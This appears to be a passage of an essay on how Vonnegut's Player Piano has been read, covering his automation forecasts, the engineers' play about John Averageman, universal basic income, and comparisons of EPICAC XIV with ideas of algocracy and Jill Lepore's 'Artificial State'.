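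Other judgments of Vonnegut's predictions have varied with the job market. The blog post *Vonnegut's Player Piano* (January 2008) said he was clearly "off in important ways" about mass unemployment, and valued the premise mainly as a response to Wiener. By 2019 Electric Literature was calling him a trustworthy prophet, reversing Hicks's phrase. It cited a prediction that automation would eliminate 40 percent of the world's jobs within about fifteen years, and a Brookings Institution article on studies that put between 14 and 54 percent of jobs at risk. These figures are also forecasts, and they vary too widely to settle whether Vonnegut was right.

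A reader at Miller's Book Review raises a more basic objection, that Vonnegut did not understand economics. This reader believed the novel completely in high school but decided sixty years later that it was wrong, since progress leads to flourishing. Vonnegut had given the argument that progress leads to flourishing to one of his characters. The AEI post describes a play that the engineers put on each year at their island retreat, in which John Averageman has gone from $145 a week as a machinist to $30 in the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. The Radical says that the standard of living has fallen by eighty percent. The Young Engineer asks whether John owned a large television, a laundry console or a radar stove when he earned more. He did not, because only rich people had them, and the audience gives the Engineer the victory.

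The figures in the play are consistent with real material progress, and Vonnegut concedes this to the Engineer. But the Engineer doesn't address whether John has anything useful to do. Readers who apply the novel to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, share this concern. According to *Kurt Vonnegut's dystopian future has come to pass* (The Irish Times, 2017), the paradise such payments promise would in Vonnegut's version "look a lot like a hell". Morse's objection about consent would apply even if automation never caused mass unemployment, because it concerns who makes the plan.

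### The debate without Vonnegut

Writers on algorithmic governance usually start from sources other than Vonnegut. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) takes the idea from scholars such as the philosopher John Danaher, who calls rule by algorithm "algocracy". The worry is that algorithms gain authority while it becomes harder to see how they govern, until their rules are the final authority and people become "passive executors". Power then concentrates among those who design, own and control the systems, and rules written by private companies work as law. In the novel, Paul and his deputy are good examples of passive executors, and the national board is a plausible example of the people who benefit.

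Consent is central to the historian Jill Lepore's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. She tells Kane in the interview *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* that the Artificial State is both a fantasy and something people are now building, in which machines govern humans without their consent. The machines belong to corporations owned by people nobody elected. Lepore accepts some government computing. American officials have used tabulating machines to count the census since the late nineteenth century and mainframe computers to process veterans' benefits, and she regards these as ordinary improvements in speed and efficiency.

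Lepore's distinction is useful for EPICAC XIV, which does both kinds of work. A computer that calculated the Corps's pay under a policy set by elected officials would resemble the one that handles veterans' benefits, but in the novel President Lynn has no such policy to give EPICAC XIV. Lepore's definition involves corporate ownership, whereas EPICAC XIV is government property under Army guard. However, the industry leaders who plan alongside it are unelected, like the corporate owners in her definition.

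Lepore's favourite fictional precedent is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters live in single rooms where the Machine provides everything, and die when it breaks down. EPICAC XIV does not break down, so the people of Homestead have to object to a machine that works. The Ghost Shirt Society does this in its manifesto, demanding that people have a say in whether machines replace them. Miller's Book Review points out that the manifesto does not make clear how they would get that say, and that the society signed Paul's name to it without asking him.
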